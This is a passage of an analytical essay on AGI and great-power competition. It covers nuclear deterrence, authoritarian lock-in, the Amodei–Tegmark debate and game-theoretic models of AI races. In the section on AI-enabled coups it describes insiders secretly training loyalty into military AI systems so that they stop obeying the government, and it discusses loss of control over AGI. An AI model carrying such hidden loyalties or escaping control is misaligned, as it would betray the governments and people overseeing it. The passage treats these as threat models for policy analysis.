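Fearon's main objection, which applies to all of these plans, is that he doesn't see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate a disarming strike's chances of success. The strike happens once, thousands of uncertain steps have to go right, and nobody can rehearse it at full scale, so there is no real experience to base an estimate on. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI knew with 100% certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were, given that American cities could be destroyed if the AI were wrong.

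A state could test part of the plan by secretly tracking submarines for a year and comparing the AI's results with sightings from its own ships. Winter-Levy acknowledges that the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and 1980s, partly because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. A president whose AI had made no mistakes for a year would have more reason to trust it, but the attack itself, on every weapon at once, would still be untested.

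Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Fearon discusses, thinks computer science sets a firmer limit. An attacker has to combine readings from many sensors into one picture, and Geist argues that this may be too complex for any computer if the defender uses enough decoys. Such results usually concern the hardest cases, and computers often find good approximate answers to problems they can't solve exactly. But an approximate answer isn't good enough for an attacker that has to find every launcher. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* also reports Geist's view that AI may help the side that is hiding, acting as a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective.

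The sceptics also doubt that leaders would want to try. Fearon thinks a government would rarely consider the political gains worth the risk. Pimpale replies that greater accuracy would let attackers use much smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths in the target country from tens of millions to tens of thousands. This could weaken the moral objection to a first strike, but his estimate assumes the strike works. If it failed, the attacker could lose millions of its own people.

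Most of these arguments assume that the defender has time to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe a contest of moves and countermoves, and Lalwani says a very fast takeoff (a sudden jump in AI capability) could change the calculation. Fearon acknowledges that politics and organisation would affect how quickly a state could strengthen its forces. The attacker would face the same delays, though, because it would have to build new weapons and train its forces to use them.

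A lead of six to nine months is very unlikely to defeat a large and well-protected nuclear arsenal. The satellites and interceptors needed to do so would take longer than that to build, and the other side would see many of them going up. If the lead grew to several years and the leader had automated factories, there would be much less reason to expect deterrence to hold. Smaller arsenals would be at risk sooner, because the attacker would have fewer weapons to find.

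AGI could still matter in a war that stopped short of conquest. Fearon thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AGI would favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors and weapons can find them. He worries more about AGI helping individuals and small groups to make biological weapons than about one great power disarming another. He concludes that fear of China getting AGI first doesn't justify an all-out race or an attack.

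### Means that nobody can foresee

The methods discussed so far are ones that people have already thought of, but a superintelligence might find others. The political scientists Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, write that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Rendall and colleagues suggest that in speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear deterrent, we may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report that compares a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Aschenbrenner suggests that a superintelligence might find a way to deactivate all nuclear weapons remotely.

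No list of countermeasures can refute the claim that a superintelligence could defeat deterrence, since it might have an answer to each of them. Fearon compares the argument to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. He says that if we may credit AGI with any power that physics allows, we can imagine infinitely many threats and protect ourselves against none of them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all AGI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing for these powers wouldn't make sense either, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

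This objection shows that the argument is a poor guide to policy, but it doesn't show that it's false. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They note that people could hardly have conceived of viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't make an unknown weapon probable, since plenty of things that people couldn't conceive of have also turned out to be impossible.

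Some limits would apply to a superintelligence whatever it invented. Fearon notes that it couldn't break the laws of physics, or predict a general's choice if the general tossed a coin in private. It also couldn't recover information that its sensors never recorded. If a submarine's sound is completely lost in background noise before it reaches a microphone, no amount of intelligence will find the submarine from that recording. But a superintelligence might design a better microphone, or find a way to disarm the submarine without locating it. Fearon accepts that these limits are loose.

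To defeat nuclear deterrence, the superintelligence's owner would need to build the new weapon, believe it would work against an arsenal nobody had ever attacked, and use it before the rival's own AI found the same idea or a defence against it. Each of these takes time or trust, even if the AI invents the weapon in an afternoon. A government might come to trust an AI that had already done many things its scientists thought impossible, so a surprise attack could still succeed. But these requirements give us reason to doubt that a superintelligence would make its owner safe from retaliation as soon as it was switched on. The gorilla comparison is also incomplete because governments, unlike gorillas, have spent 80 years preparing for an intelligent enemy.

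### Fear for a deterrent that is safe

Governments have to decide how to protect their nuclear weapons before scholars settle whether AGI could defeat deterrence. They must therefore plan around what a rival might be able to do, and may respond to a threat that never materialises. American strategy gives other countries some reason to worry. Center for Global Security Research (2026) notes that the United States still plans to limit the damage from a nuclear war partly by attacking the enemy's nuclear forces, and keeps weapons for that purpose.

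Missile defence shows how states can respond when they fear for their nuclear deterrent. American defences cannot stop a large Russian or Chinese attack. Even so, Fearon reports that Russian concern about them, and about America's withdrawal from the treaty that limited them, seems to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. In a white paper of November 2025, China accused the United States of "blurring the line between missile defense and strategic offense on purpose", according to the Arms Control Association. The white paper also described improvements to China's early warning, its command systems and its missiles' ability to get through defences. China's public explanation for these improvements is that its deterrent is in danger, though it may have had other reasons and used missile defence as an excuse.

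AI could cause the same reaction before anyone has built a new weapon. Pimpale expects that if major powers merely come to believe that AI research may weaken their deterrents, they will have reasons to build more warheads and give themselves less time to decide whether to launch. In another chapter of the RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close anyone is to building it. Those beliefs may already go further than the evidence supports. A commentary for the Lowy Institute, for example, says that mutually assured destruction "is no longer a deterrent".

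A state that fears its nuclear missiles would not survive an attack has some fairly safe options, such as building quieter submarines. Preparing to launch on warning, before the enemy's warheads land, is much more dangerous. Leaders would have only minutes to decide whether an alarm was real, so a faulty sensor could start a nuclear war even if no AI could find the state's submarines.

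## What a rival might do with a dominant position

If a rival had a large lead and its AGI did what its government wanted, nuclear weapons would probably still protect other nuclear powers from conquest for some time, but they would do much less to protect those countries' trade or allies. People who worry about a Chinese lead fear several outcomes, and the milder ones would require a much smaller advantage than the worst.

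### From trade pressure to permanent rule

The mildest use of a dominant position would be commercial and diplomatic pressure. If another country's hospitals, banks and tax offices ran on Chinese AI, Beijing could threaten to cut them off during a dispute. It did something similar in 2025, when it restricted exports of rare-earth metals during a trade conflict with the United States. Losing access to Chinese AI would be expensive but survivable if there were another supplier, and far worse if only one country had AGI to sell. The United States, which is ahead now, could apply pressure too. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Washington should be ready to use threats to get a mutual deal on slowing AI development, because he thinks China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

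A forced settlement over Taiwan would be more serious. China claims the island, and Halem (2025) notes that China has many ways to coerce Taiwan without force. A China with much better AI might shut down Taiwan's ports and power grid for a day and then offer terms. It wouldn't have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since Taiwan has no nuclear weapons and an American president would have to decide whether to risk American cities for Taiwan. If conflicts between nuclear powers resemble auctions, as Fearon argues, China might well outbid the United States. A settlement could also give China control of the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips, which might extend its lead in AI.

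Some also fear that China would export its surveillance methods. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), security services in Xinjiang have combined facial recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring to repress people on a scale that human staff alone couldn't manage. Anthropic adds that Chinese exports of this technology already help autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent, and that better AI will make surveillance cheaper and more thorough. The company competes with Chinese laboratories and wants tighter restrictions on their chips, so it stands to benefit from this argument, but the repression in Xinjiang is well documented.

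China doesn't need to be first for this to happen. If its AI is seven months behind America's, its police get each new capability seven months late. An American lead would keep those capabilities from them only if the United States could also stop China from copying the technology or running it on a large scale.

The worst of these outcomes is authoritarian rule that never ends, either within China's sphere of influence or across the whole world.

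### How AI could make a political order permanent

Lock-in means making a political order or a set of values so secure that it can no longer be changed. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses ancient China to show that values can persist for a very long time even without advanced technology. Several schools of thought competed there until the Qin dynasty imposed Legalism and tried to suppress the others. The Qin fell after about 15 years, and the Han dynasty later adopted Confucianism, which remained influential for some two thousand years.

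But even successful regimes have had weaknesses. Rulers die and their heirs disagree with them, soldiers refuse to fire on crowds, and foreign armies invade. MacAskill argues that AGI could remove many of these weaknesses, because software doesn't age and can make exact copies of itself.

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that a regime with AGI could probably keep an institution pursuing the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The regime could store a detailed record of its values in many places, together with AI systems that understand and share them. These systems could compare copies and repair any that had changed. If a situation arose that the founders hadn't considered, an original copy of the AI could be run again to judge it.

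Keeping several copies greatly reduces the risk of lasting corruption. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and at the end of the year any copy that differs from the majority is repaired to match it. With three copies, the chance that most are corrupted in the same year is about 0.03%. With eleven, it is less than one in two billion. These figures hold only if the copies fail independently. If the original had a hidden flaw, every copy would have it too, and the repairs would not remove it.

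The argument also depends on large assumptions. The AI has to be under reliable control, and the institution has to be strong enough to defeat any outside challenger, which requires either a decisive strategic advantage or the agreement of the other major powers. Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that lock-in would be technically feasible, not that a government with AGI would attempt it.

Rulers may not want a permanent regime, either. Mikhail Gorbachev inherited a police state in 1985 and chose to loosen it. Obedient AI would have protected him from a revolt, but it would not have stopped him from making reforms. To make a regime permanent, its leader would have to give up his own power to change it, or at least deny that power to his successors. Some dictators might do so gladly, but others might not trust an AI to keep the regime as they left it.

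### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the best-known case that democracies must stay ahead. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would build AI quickly, keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries, and use AI to achieve military superiority. It would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, its adversaries would become isolated and eventually find it better to accept the offer than to keep competing. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

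In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei fears that AI could strengthen autocrats at home and abroad. Autocrats currently need people to carry out their orders, and most people will refuse to be cruel beyond some point, a limit that armed drones don't have. AI could also read all of a country's electronic messages and list everyone who disagreed with the government, while personal AI assistants that had known people for years gradually talked them into loyalty. Amodei imagines 50 million AI geniuses in a data centre, all working for one country's armed forces. If nobody else had anything similar, he thinks, other countries would be like mice at war with humans. Combined with the tools of repression, this military advantage could lead to a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship.

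Amodei isn't sure that nuclear weapons would prevent this. He raises the attacks on submarines and command systems discussed in the last section, and also suggests that a rival might use surveillance and propaganda to take over a country so gradually that there was never an obvious moment to threaten retaliation. Better submarines wouldn't prevent that. But people there would first have to let the rival's AI into their phones and offices, and a government that noticed the danger could ban it.

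He also thinks a balance of power wouldn't be enough, because each great power could still use AI to repress its own people, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. This is a reason to fear advanced AI in China even if America has something better. It also explains his emphasis on denying China chips, which he calls perhaps the single most important action available.

By September, Amodei had decided that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he asks companies to slow down to give them time to make their models safe. But he would let democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over China, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), which quotes the passage. He calls a Chinese lead a "grave danger". He expects Chinese projects to take risks of losing control that American companies are trying to avoid, and thinks that if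 the projects kept control anyway, they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with drones.

Bauschard objects that Amodei doesn't say how large this lead would be or how it would become military power. A better model doesn't by itself build drones or get them to the battlefield. Anthropic has argued that a government could deploy a new capability, such as autonomous targeting, within weeks. That may be true of software for drones an army already has, but building the millions or billions of drones Amodei describes would take much longer. His argument is therefore far stronger for a lead of several years than for one of several months.

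### Tegmark's reply

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the entente would defeat its own purpose, because if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, which would leave the winner better off than the loser. He thinks people are much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so everyone loses when either side finishes.

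Tegmark would rather governments encouraged "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with particular goals, such as finding new drugs or preventing road accidents. Developers of AGI would have to prove that their systems were safe before deploying them, much as drug companies do, and the rules for the riskiest systems would cover development too. He expects America and China to adopt such rules out of self-interest, since neither wants its own companies to release a system that nobody can control. They could then press other countries to do the same. He thinks both would gain far more from tool AI than either could from dominating the world.

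Tegmark's reply is that neither China nor anyone else would have AGI under control. He doesn't show that China would behave well if it did, so most of Amodei's fears remain if Tegmark is wrong about control. Tegmark's proposal also needs both governments to share his pessimism, because a government that thought it could control AGI would see its rival's ban as an opportunity. Still, he exposes a gap in the entente plan, which assumes that a coalition can build AI as fast as possible and be confident of controlling it. Amodei himself now wants to go more slowly.

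### What China's leaders want

Amodei's argument also depends on China's government wanting power over other countries. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a *Current Affairs* magazine article, objects that "authoritarian" describes how a state treats its own citizens, and that the danger to everyone else depends on whether the state is aggressive. The article notes that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from AI-enabled repression.

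Scholars disagree about China's ambitions. In *The Long Game* (2021), Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, argues from Communist Party documents that China has long planned to displace American power, first in Asia and then worldwide. In *What Does China Want?* (2025), David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan conclude from official Chinese statements that China's aims are limited and have changed little, and that its leaders care most about stability at home and territory they have long claimed. Both views leave Taiwan in danger. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, but it has put growing military pressure on the island and used its coastguard to press its claims in the South China Sea.

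China's past behaviour may be a poor guide to what it would do with AGI. In the discussion of Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome*, one commenter suggests that countries may tend to become aggressive once they are rich and strong, even if they were passive before. Another thinks that if China had a monopoly on superintelligence and could take over the world while losing almost nothing, it obviously would.

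A government's restraint when war would bring it heavy losses is weak evidence of how it would act if war would bring almost none. This is true of any government. The more strongly we believe that overwhelming power would corrupt whoever held it, the less it matters that the holder is China.

### The democratic winner at home

Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger and democracies with advanced AI second. He also lists AI companies, further down, and admits this is awkward to say as the head of one. Democratic governments normally need thousands of soldiers and officials to turn the state against its citizens, and many of them would refuse, but a handful of people might be able to command an army of drones without anyone else's help.

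The law may not prevent abuses either. Amodei thinks the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. Nobody could listen to all those recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the political loyalties of most citizens. He wants a complete ban on mass surveillance and propaganda at home. He also wants oversight of autonomous weapons, and thinks this may have to involve more than the executive branch.

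In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how someone might get around such rules. A president could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him personally. Or a few people at an AI company could secretly train loyalty to themselves into models that the government later bought for its armed forces, and nobody would see the coup coming until the systems stopped obeying the government.

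A democracy that reaches AGI first also has to remain a democracy afterwards, and racing might make that harder if it puts the best AI in a few secretive projects with close ties to the military. Elections, courts and a free press still give Americans ways to resist that people in China don't have, so the risk of permanent dictatorship is probably lower if America wins, though not zero. If, to use invented numbers, the risk were 10% with China first and 4% with America first, racing could reduce it by at most six percentage points, even if it guaranteed an American victory.

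### The same argument in Beijing

Waller warns in *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* that America can tolerate "no peer competitor in AI" and must always dominate. If a Chinese analyst wrote the same about China, many Americans would take it as proof that China wanted to rule the world.

Amodei's proposals are more careful, but they also look threatening to a rival state. He wants democracies to be able to contain autocracies, and to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that an American lead would endanger his government's survival. American forces have also overthrown several foreign governments, most recently with large invasions in Afghanistan and Iraq. Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI as Cold War* that the state-backed newspaper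 Global Times has already accused Amodei of trying to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

An American victory and a Chinese one would affect people differently. Chinese leaders would have reason to fear an American victory, but ordinary Chinese people might lose little by it, and those who want more freedom might gain. Many ordinary Americans would lose something they value if the Chinese Communist Party could dictate terms to their government. How the winner treats foreigners might matter more to people in Brazil or India, who can't vote in the United States or China.

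The fear of being at another state's mercy remains after this exchange. Neither government could rely on the other's good intentions, because intentions can change and new leaders would inherit the same AI.

### Between triumph and disaster

Much of this debate compares a world that China dominates with one that America dominates. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), a RAND report, considers eight scenarios, which differ mainly in how centralised AGI development is and who benefits. If only a few projects can build AGI, either America or a rival could gain a large advantage. If many can, power may spread to other states and to companies or groups that no government controls well. The scenarios also include outcomes where neither America nor China comes out on top, and where AGI development stops.

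Many outcomes lie between the extremes. In one, offered as an illustration rather than a forecast, China reaches AGI first, sells it cheaply to half the world, and wins most arguments about trade and technical standards. America follows some months later and remains secure because of its nuclear weapons. Americans are poorer and less influential than they had hoped, and Taiwan might be in serious trouble. That would be a bad outcome for the United States, but Britain has lost influence on this scale without losing its freedom.

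Companies could also end up with more power than either government. Their home country would then matter less than whether anyone could make them obey the law.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States once had sole possession of a revolutionary weapon, the atomic bomb, from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The Soviet Union was America's main rival and a brutal dictatorship, and many Americans expected it to get the bomb eventually.

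The American monopoly on the atomic bomb brought surprisingly little leverage. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make the Soviets more cooperative when foreign ministers met in London in September 1945. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about it and conceded almost nothing, and the meeting ended without agreement. Over the next few years, the Soviet Union tightened its grip on Eastern Europe and rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. In 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. President Truman supplied the city by air and sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs. The bomb didn't stop Stalin from starting the blockade, though fear of it may have discouraged him from shooting down the transport planes.

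Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any potential enemy's ability to make atomic weapons before that enemy became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, privately told the American ambassador in London that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless the Soviets left Berlin and eastern Germany.

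Truman never took this course, partly because an attack might not have worked. America had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and around 50 in mid-1948. In 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities and estimated that it would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry. They didn't think this would make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe. Officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

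There were also moral objections. In 1950, after the monopoly had ended, the policy paper NSC-68 advised against a surprise attack, because many Americans would find it repugnant and it probably wouldn't force the Soviet government to give in. Truman said publicly that year that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

This history counts against the assumption that a state with a decisive weapon will automatically use it to rule the world. America's nuclear monopoly lasted about four years, much longer than any current lead in AI, and America still didn't prevent the Soviet Union from catching up. But some of America's restraint came from scruples that Stalin might not have had, so we can't tell from this case how a dictatorship would have used the monopoly.

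Atomic bombs were also too destructive to be useful in minor disputes. Truman couldn't credibly threaten to destroy Moscow over the wording of a treaty. A state with a large lead in AI could choose how much damage to do, whether by stealing secrets, disrupting a port or withholding a service. It might also be able to sabotage its rival's laboratories without killing anyone, an option Groves didn't have.

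Atomic bombs also couldn't help design better bombs. America still had to mine the uranium and build each weapon with scarce specialists, and its head start didn't slow Soviet physicists. If AGI improved itself, the leader's advantage could grow during the monopoly instead of shrinking. But the Soviet Union had only a large army to retaliate with during America's monopoly. America and China both have nuclear weapons, so a leader tempted to use AGI against the other would have more to fear than Truman did.

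## Weighing a rival's victory against loss of control

Dario Amodei fears what China would do with AGI, while Max Tegmark thinks nobody could control it. A government deciding whether to race has to weigh both dangers, because racing makes a rival's victory less likely but leaves less time to make AGI safe. The risk of losing control that a government will accept depends largely on how bad it thinks defeat would be.

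### When racing pays

Racing pays if

Racing a rival to AGI lowers the combined expected harm from the rival's victory and from loss of control if the fall in the chance that the rival wins, multiplied by the badness of its victory, is greater than the rise in the chance of losing control, multiplied by the badness of losing control.

Suppose racing would cut the rival's chance of winning by 30 percentage points but raise the chance of losing control by 10 points, and loss of control has a badness score of 100. If a rival's victory scores 20, racing prevents 6 units of expected harm (0.3 × 20) and adds 10 (0.1 × 100), so it is a mistake. At a score of 50, racing prevents 15 units and still adds only 10, so it is worthwhile. The break-even score is about 33.

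A government that raised its score from 20 to 50 after hearing warnings about the rival would start racing, even though the technology and the odds had not changed.

Someone who expects a Chinese victory to bring trade pressure and a forced settlement over Taiwan might give it a score of 10 or 20. Someone who expects a permanent worldwide dictatorship might say 80, and some people would say 100 or more. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". The arithmetic is consistent with this warning,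 since a state that gave its rival's victory a score of 100 would accept an increase of nearly 30 points in the risk of losing control in exchange for a 30-point fall in its rival's chances.

Other people think loss of control would be far worse than any foreign government, because it could kill everyone and prevent all future generations from existing. If we score the harm of defeat at 50 and the harm of losing control at 1,000, racing is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of losing control by less than 1.5 percentage points.

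### When both states race

The rule treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but the rival can do the same calculation. In the invented example below, each state has a 45% chance of winning if neither races, and whoever builds AGI has a 10% chance of losing control of it.

| | Neither races | Only A races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 45% | 65% | 35% |
| B wins | 45% | 15% | 35% |
| Loss of control | 10% | 20% | 30% |

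Whatever the other state does, racing cuts that state's chance of winning by 30 percentage points and raises the risk of losing control by 10. If both states score defeat at 50, both therefore race. Neither gains an advantage over the other, but the risk of losing control triples, and each state's expected harm, by its own scoring, rises from 32.5 to 47.5. If both had scored defeat at 20, neither would have raced.

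### Enmity in the race models

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reach a similar result mathematically. In their model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the team's safety level.

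A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is what Armstrong and his co-authors call "enmity". At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the badness of a rival's victory divided by the badness of losing control. The scores of 20 and 50 above correspond to enmities of 0.2 and 0.5.

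The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, which is complete safety. With two teams and μ at 1, there is no risk at an enmity of 0.5. At an enmity of 1, each team cuts its safety to 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams at the same enmity, it is 80%. Each team is still as likely to finish first as it would be if all of them took every precaution.

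With two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know how capable each of them is, because a leader that sees a competitor close behind cuts safety precautions to stay ahead. Openness could therefore make a race more dangerous, though Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

The risk falls if skill matters more than cutting corners. If μ were 2 instead of 1, two completely hostile teams that didn't know their capabilities would still take every precaution. The model doesn't cover enmity above 1, so it leaves out anyone who would prefer a catastrophe to a rival's victory.

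*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about international races for risky technologies, models two states that learn as they go. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker one that it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version gives it a better chance of finishing first but carries a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. A state that waits long enough to master the technology can deploy it without risk. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, where e is enmity and is again below 1.

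In this model, the effects of most factors depend on the circumstances, but greater enmity never makes a disaster less likely. The draft suggests that Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to catch up with a new American weapon, while Russia might.

A state that is far behind tends to give up, and two states that are level may both wait until they understand the technology better. The danger comes from a hostile state that is behind but could still win with the AI it already has. It would probably lose by waiting, so it goes ahead despite the risk. The leader may then hurry too, to finish before the other state causes a disaster. China's lag of six to nine months could put it in this position if its leaders thought slightly older AI would be enough to win. The same would apply to the United States if it fell behind.

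Safety research can also backfire. In one of the draft's examples, one state is ahead and enmity is 0.3. Both states deploy the most powerful version they can if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%, but hold it back if the chance is above about 20%. A discovery that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would make a disaster more likely overall, because the states would start using a version they had previously held back. Large enough improvements would make them safer. Stafford and colleagues also find that this problem is less likely when enmity is high, since very hostile states are already using their most dangerous technology.

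In these models, enmity means how bad losing would be for a state, which the state can reduce without liking its rival any better. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States try neither to win the race nor to slow it down, but instead make its AI industry more resilient and find ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. If this worked, a Chinese victory would do less harm, and an American government would have less reason to gamble on preventing one.

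### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The example with two states is a prisoner's dilemma if defeat scores 50. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. An agreement has to punish cheating in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt it may only need to assure each side that the other is complying.

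*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two identical countries that each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one develops AGI, and accelerating makes the AGI more dangerous. The countries are more likely to accelerate if they think the benefits of being first exceed the added risks. If they think the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

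In this model, the country that comes second also gains something, because it can adopt the AGI the other developed. Countries can therefore race for a bigger prize even if neither thinks defeat would be a catastrophe. But Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and agree about the risks, which may not be true of Washington and Beijing. A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse and proliferation, and suggests that these could create the conditions for cooperation.

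In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the prisoner's dilemma that they think supporters of racing have in mind, then revise it in three steps. The numbers below are one state's payoffs (higher is better).

| | Neither races | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Adding catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
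| Doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order of the numbers matters, but that order depends on their final step. Before that step, a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and does better by racing if its rival races. Their conclusion therefore holds only if cooperation reduces the risks enough to break the tie, which would probably require governments to have some way to check on each other.

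They could also have made their case stronger. If the winner might not dominate, being the only state to hold back is less bad than supporters of racing think, yet they keep the payoff for it at 0 throughout. If that payoff were above 1 in the last row, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did. They acknowledge in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, which would weaken the case for racing even against a state certain to race.

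The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how high the risk must be before the race becomes a stag hunt, in which each side does best to hold back if the other does. If the rival holds back, building AGI alone is worse than doing nothing when the chance of losing control is greater than W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from losing control. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The post replies to Hunter Ash, who argued that the risk would have to be "well north of 50%" to deter anyone from building AGI. The formula gives 50% only if losing control is exactly as bad as winning is good.

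This formula leaves out the harm of defeat because it assumes that the rival really does hold back and so can't win. That is why it differs from the rule at the start of this section. In practice a government couldn't be sure that its rival was holding back. Suppose a state values winning at 10 and losing control at −100, the chance of losing control is 20% whoever builds AGI, and two racing states are equally likely to finish first. If the state values defeat at −10, it should hold back unless it thinks the chance that its rival is racing in secret is above 60%. If it values defeat at −50, that threshold falls to 33%. An agreement to hold back can therefore survive less suspicion when the two states fear each other's victory more.

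Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the post also quotes, expects such agreements to fail because breaking out of them would be too easy and too tempting. A commenter adds that leaders might value winning more than the post assumes. A leader who thinks superintelligence could cure ageing may believe that a delay would mean their own death, and would accept a higher risk to avoid it.

### Spending a lead on safety

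Rendall and colleagues quote a passage on safety in which Aschenbrenner writes that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country nine months ahead can pause for six months to make its systems safer and still finish first, which is impossible with a lead of only a week.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6 if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 if enmity is 1. A larger lead makes the leader more careful, but a leader that is very afraid of losing uses more of that lead to stay ahead.

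Supporters of racing also argue that safety research needs advanced models, because findings from weak systems may not apply to stronger ones, and strong systems could do some of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one arrived. They add that discovering that a model is dangerous helps little if the developer can't stop without falling behind. A developer with a large lead could stop, so this objection applies to a close race more than to Aschenbrenner's plan to build a large lead. But a country that tries to build one may end up in a close race, because its rival can speed up too.

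The plan also requires the leader to use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced that it intends to pursue "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intended. They add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would let America reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war, and would then either accept American safety rules or lose its government with acceptable harm to the United States.

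A government that fears defeat enough to race would probably be reluctant to slow down when it was close to winning. Amodei's proposal to slow down by no more than America's lead comes closest to a plan for using that lead, but it depends on knowing how long the lead is. Estimates range from four months to more than nine, so a cautious official would plan for four months.

### If the rival is careless

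Racing could even reduce the risk of losing control if the rival is much more careless. Suppose a careful state has a 10% chance of losing control of any AGI it builds, its careless rival has a 40% chance, and they are equally likely to finish first. The overall risk is 25%. If the careful state races, its risk doubles to 20%, but its chance of finishing first rises to 80%. The overall risk falls to 24%, and the rival is also less likely to win.

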